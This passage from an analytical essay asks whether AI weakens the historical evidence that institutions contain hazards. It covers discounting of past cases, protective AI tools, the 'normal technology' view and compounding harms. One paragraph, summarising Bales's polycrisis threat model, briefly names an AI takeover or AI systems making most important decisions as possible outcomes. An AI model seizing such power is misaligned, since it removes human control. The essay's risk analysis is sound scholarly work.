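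Suppose a planner expects institutions to fail in 5% of challenges and is about as confident as someone who has seen one failure in 20. (Statisticians write this as Beta(1, 19).) The historical record contains *n* challenges, of which *f* ended in failure, and the planner gives it weight *w*. The new estimate is

(1 + *wf*) ÷ (20 + *wn*)

If the record consists of 20 challenges, all contained, the results are:

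| Weight on the record | Estimated failure rate | Chance that the true rate is above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| One quarter | 4% | 8% |
| None | 5% | 13.5% |

Discounting the record moves the estimate back towards the planner's starting point, which doesn't in itself imply danger. If there had been four failures in the 20 challenges, discounting the record would lower the estimate from 12.5% at full weight to 8% at quarter weight. Anyone who argues that society is in danger because history no longer applies needs separate evidence that the changed institutions work badly. But the discount should still matter to a planner who worries about the worst case. With the actual record, moving from full to quarter weight raises the estimate by only 1.5 points but makes a failure rate above 10% five times as likely.

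A longer record helps less than one might expect. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives how many past cases an analyst should effectively count. For a single failure rate, the rule is

1/*E* = 1/*N* + 2*D*

*N* is the number of past cases, *E* is the number they are worth, and *D* measures how much the old and new conditions differ. Suppose the old institutions failed 2% of the time and the new ones fail 10% of the time, which makes *D* about 0.05. Twenty past cases are then worth between six and seven, and a million are worth only about ten. If the institutions had improved, from failing 10% of the time to 2%, a million cases would be worth only about six. These figures are rough because the rule is an approximation for large samples.

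The planner can't calculate *D* without knowing the new failure rate, which is the unknown being estimated. A rough guess may be enough, since Reznik shows that using twice the ideal weight reduces accuracy only slightly. The starting estimate is a bigger problem. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI risk has no useful class of similar past events to draw on, and that forecasters' probabilities often differ by orders of magnitude. Giving the record less weight makes the result depend more on the starting estimate. With the confidence assumed here, 20 contained challenges halve any starting estimate at full weight but reduce it by only a fifth at quarter weight.

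### Building protective tools first

Writers on AI's overall effect disagree about whether people can make it a security factor in time. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt are among the more hopeful. Their *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Forethought, 2025) calls for faster work on AI applications that help people foresee dangers, reach and verify agreements, or deal with a specific threat, for example by screening for pandemic viruses.

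Their best argument is about the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose AI will let people design a dangerous virus in January 2028, but tools that can recognise such designs in DNA orders will arrive only in June. Speeding up the screening tools by six months would close the gap, even though both technologies were coming anyway. Developers could do this by collecting training data, writing good performance tests or persuading AI companies to contribute computing power. One group can speed up a protective tool by itself, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually requires many groups to agree.

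But a tool protects people only once an institution uses it. The satellite model in Wisconsin found plenty of manure on frozen fields, but most of it was legal. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt include barriers to adoption among the things to work on, but hiring, testing and changing the rules can take longer than building the software. They also acknowledge that a deliberate effort might produce the most profitable tools only weeks or months sooner than the market would, and that coordination tools could help a small clique take and keep power.

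The evidence that such tools work is strong for forecasting but much weaker for negotiation.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, as electricity's did. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them. AI adoption can look faster than it is. In August 2024, about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. On this view, institutions have time to adapt, and much of the historical record still applies.

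Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks of any kind. They favour measures that would be useful however AI turns out, such as early-warning systems, technical staff in government, protection for whistleblowers and support for a free press. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because everyone would then depend on the same few models.

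The figure for working hours is more than two years old. Other people's use of AI can also overwhelm an institution even if it adopts AI slowly itself. People representing themselves in court, for example, started filing more documents without first needing the kind of redesign a factory might. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a similar point about misuse in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), noting that an attacker can skip the slow process of changing an organisation.

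That essay replies to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), in which the journalist Derek Thompson asks whether AI is normal. Thompson largely accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the labour market. But he argues that AI creates dangers its developers can't foresee, and that these justify extraordinary powers, such as the power to stop companies from releasing a product. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that such controls would have to become ever stricter, because rivals can match the leading models within months. They would rather strengthen the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids.

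They also concede that the US government is bad at this kind of work, after decades of accumulating veto points and procedures. This is the weakest part of their position, because resilience depends on competent institutions and AI may be making some of them less competent. Their later statements are more guarded. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework is correct unless there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call institutions an important source of stability but say they need serious reforms.

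### Harms that compound

The philosopher Adam Bales worries about many moderate harms arriving together. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how they could do far more damage in combination than they would separately, mainly by weakening society's ability to respond to anything. He suggests four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state.
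- Repeated emergencies exhaust officials and the public, as COVID-19 at times left British hospitals with little spare capacity.
- Rich people protect themselves from the harm and lose interest in fixing it.
- False information and rapid change make it harder to agree on what is wrong.

Suppose an office receives 100 files a month and can process 120. If it loses 15% of its staff, it can still process 102. If it instead receives 15% more files, its full staff can handle all 115. But if both happen, it falls behind by 13 files every month. Someone who studied each change separately would wrongly conclude that the office could keep up.

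Bales thinks compounding harms could lead to an extreme concentration of power, to AI systems making most important decisions, or to an AI takeover. He mentions only briefly that these harms could also leave society more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war. AI would have to do less to contribute to a catastrophe in this way than in the others, because the pandemic or war itself would come from another source.

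Bales claims only that this outcome is plausible enough to deserve study, and he deliberately leaves out most of what could prevent it. For example, AI might strengthen governments, or a dramatic accident might lead to rules that prevent other harms. His argument therefore can't show whether AI's overall effect is good or bad, but it does give a reason to look for agencies that are losing staff while receiving more work, as US records offices and the nuclear regulator have been.

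### Does the argument about history hold?

The original argument was that past hazards left the institutions that contained them mostly intact, but AI changes those institutions, so history is now weaker evidence.

This follows only if the changes affect how well people carry out the six steps of containment. The evidence of such an effect is fairly good for peer review and public comment but weak for diplomacy.

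If AI does affect those steps, the record from before the change is weaker evidence about institutions after it. This argument doesn't require past hazards to have left their overseers intact, which helps because railways, radio and several other technologies damaged theirs. Planners who want to know how a society copes when a technology weakens its institutions can learn more from the railways than from CFCs, though there are few such cases.

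Institutions are always changing. Regulators in 1987 had no web and little email, yet the lessons of the Montreal Protocol still applied after they got both. Anyone using old cases should already have been giving them a little less weight because of such changes. AI is a reason to give them less weight still only if it changes institutions more, or faster, than the web and email did. So far, that is clear only for some institutions.

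A larger problem is that a single success rate lumps together cases that succeeded for different reasons. Even if the overall rate no longer applies, a particular method may work as well as ever, provided the conditions it relied on still hold.

### Which analogies survive

The last column of this table is a matter of judgement.

| Lesson from the past | What it relied on | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
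| Air samples can expose hidden CFC production | Instruments the cheat doesn't control | Yes |
| Trade bans can draw countries into a treaty | Goods that customs officers can stop | Yes for chemicals, mostly not for software |
| Controlling enriched uranium slows the spread of nuclear weapons | A material that is hard to make | Yes for nuclear weapons, not for AI models |
| Sharing tools that find software flaws helps defenders | Defenders with the staff to fix the flaws | Partly |
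| Thousands of letters show strong public feeling | The effort of writing a letter | No |
| Working institutions repair damaged ones | Enough institutions still working | Uncertain |

An analogy between AI and an earlier technology can fail because AI has changed the institutions that contained the earlier risk, or because the hazard is different. Uranium controls still work against nuclear weapons, but they are a poor guide to controlling AI because AI models need no equivalent material, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out. Advanced chips are a partial exception, but Kapoor and Narayanan think export controls on chips do little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. The analogy would fail even if AI had changed no institution.

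The lesson about letters fails because the institution has changed. An agency can no longer treat 20,000 emails as 20,000 people's considered views, whether the rule concerns AI or an unrelated hazard such as gas furnaces or pesticides. The argument about history predicts this kind of failure.

The lesson about software flaws comes from a period when defenders were better off than their predecessors had been. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping and search sites. Companies later used automatic tools to find flaws in their own software before attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to favour defenders in a similar way if governments invest enough. That is plausible for a large software company but less so for a small hospital with nobody to install fixes.

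People can also choose analogies to suit their conclusions. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed giving itself secret access to private messages. Courts and later officials undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They also mention dynamite, which terrorists used in attacks that led the country to accept more government surveillance. An opponent of AI controls can cite encryption and a supporter can cite dynamite, but neither example is evidence of which technology AI resembles.

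A better test is to ask what people relied on at each step of a past success. The scientists who exposed the illegal CFC-11 relied on air samples and models of the winds, and language models don't make either less reliable. Reporters and campaigners relied on what foam makers told and showed them, and a company could now answer their reports with convincing false records. Inspectors could still test a piece of foam for the gas in a laboratory.
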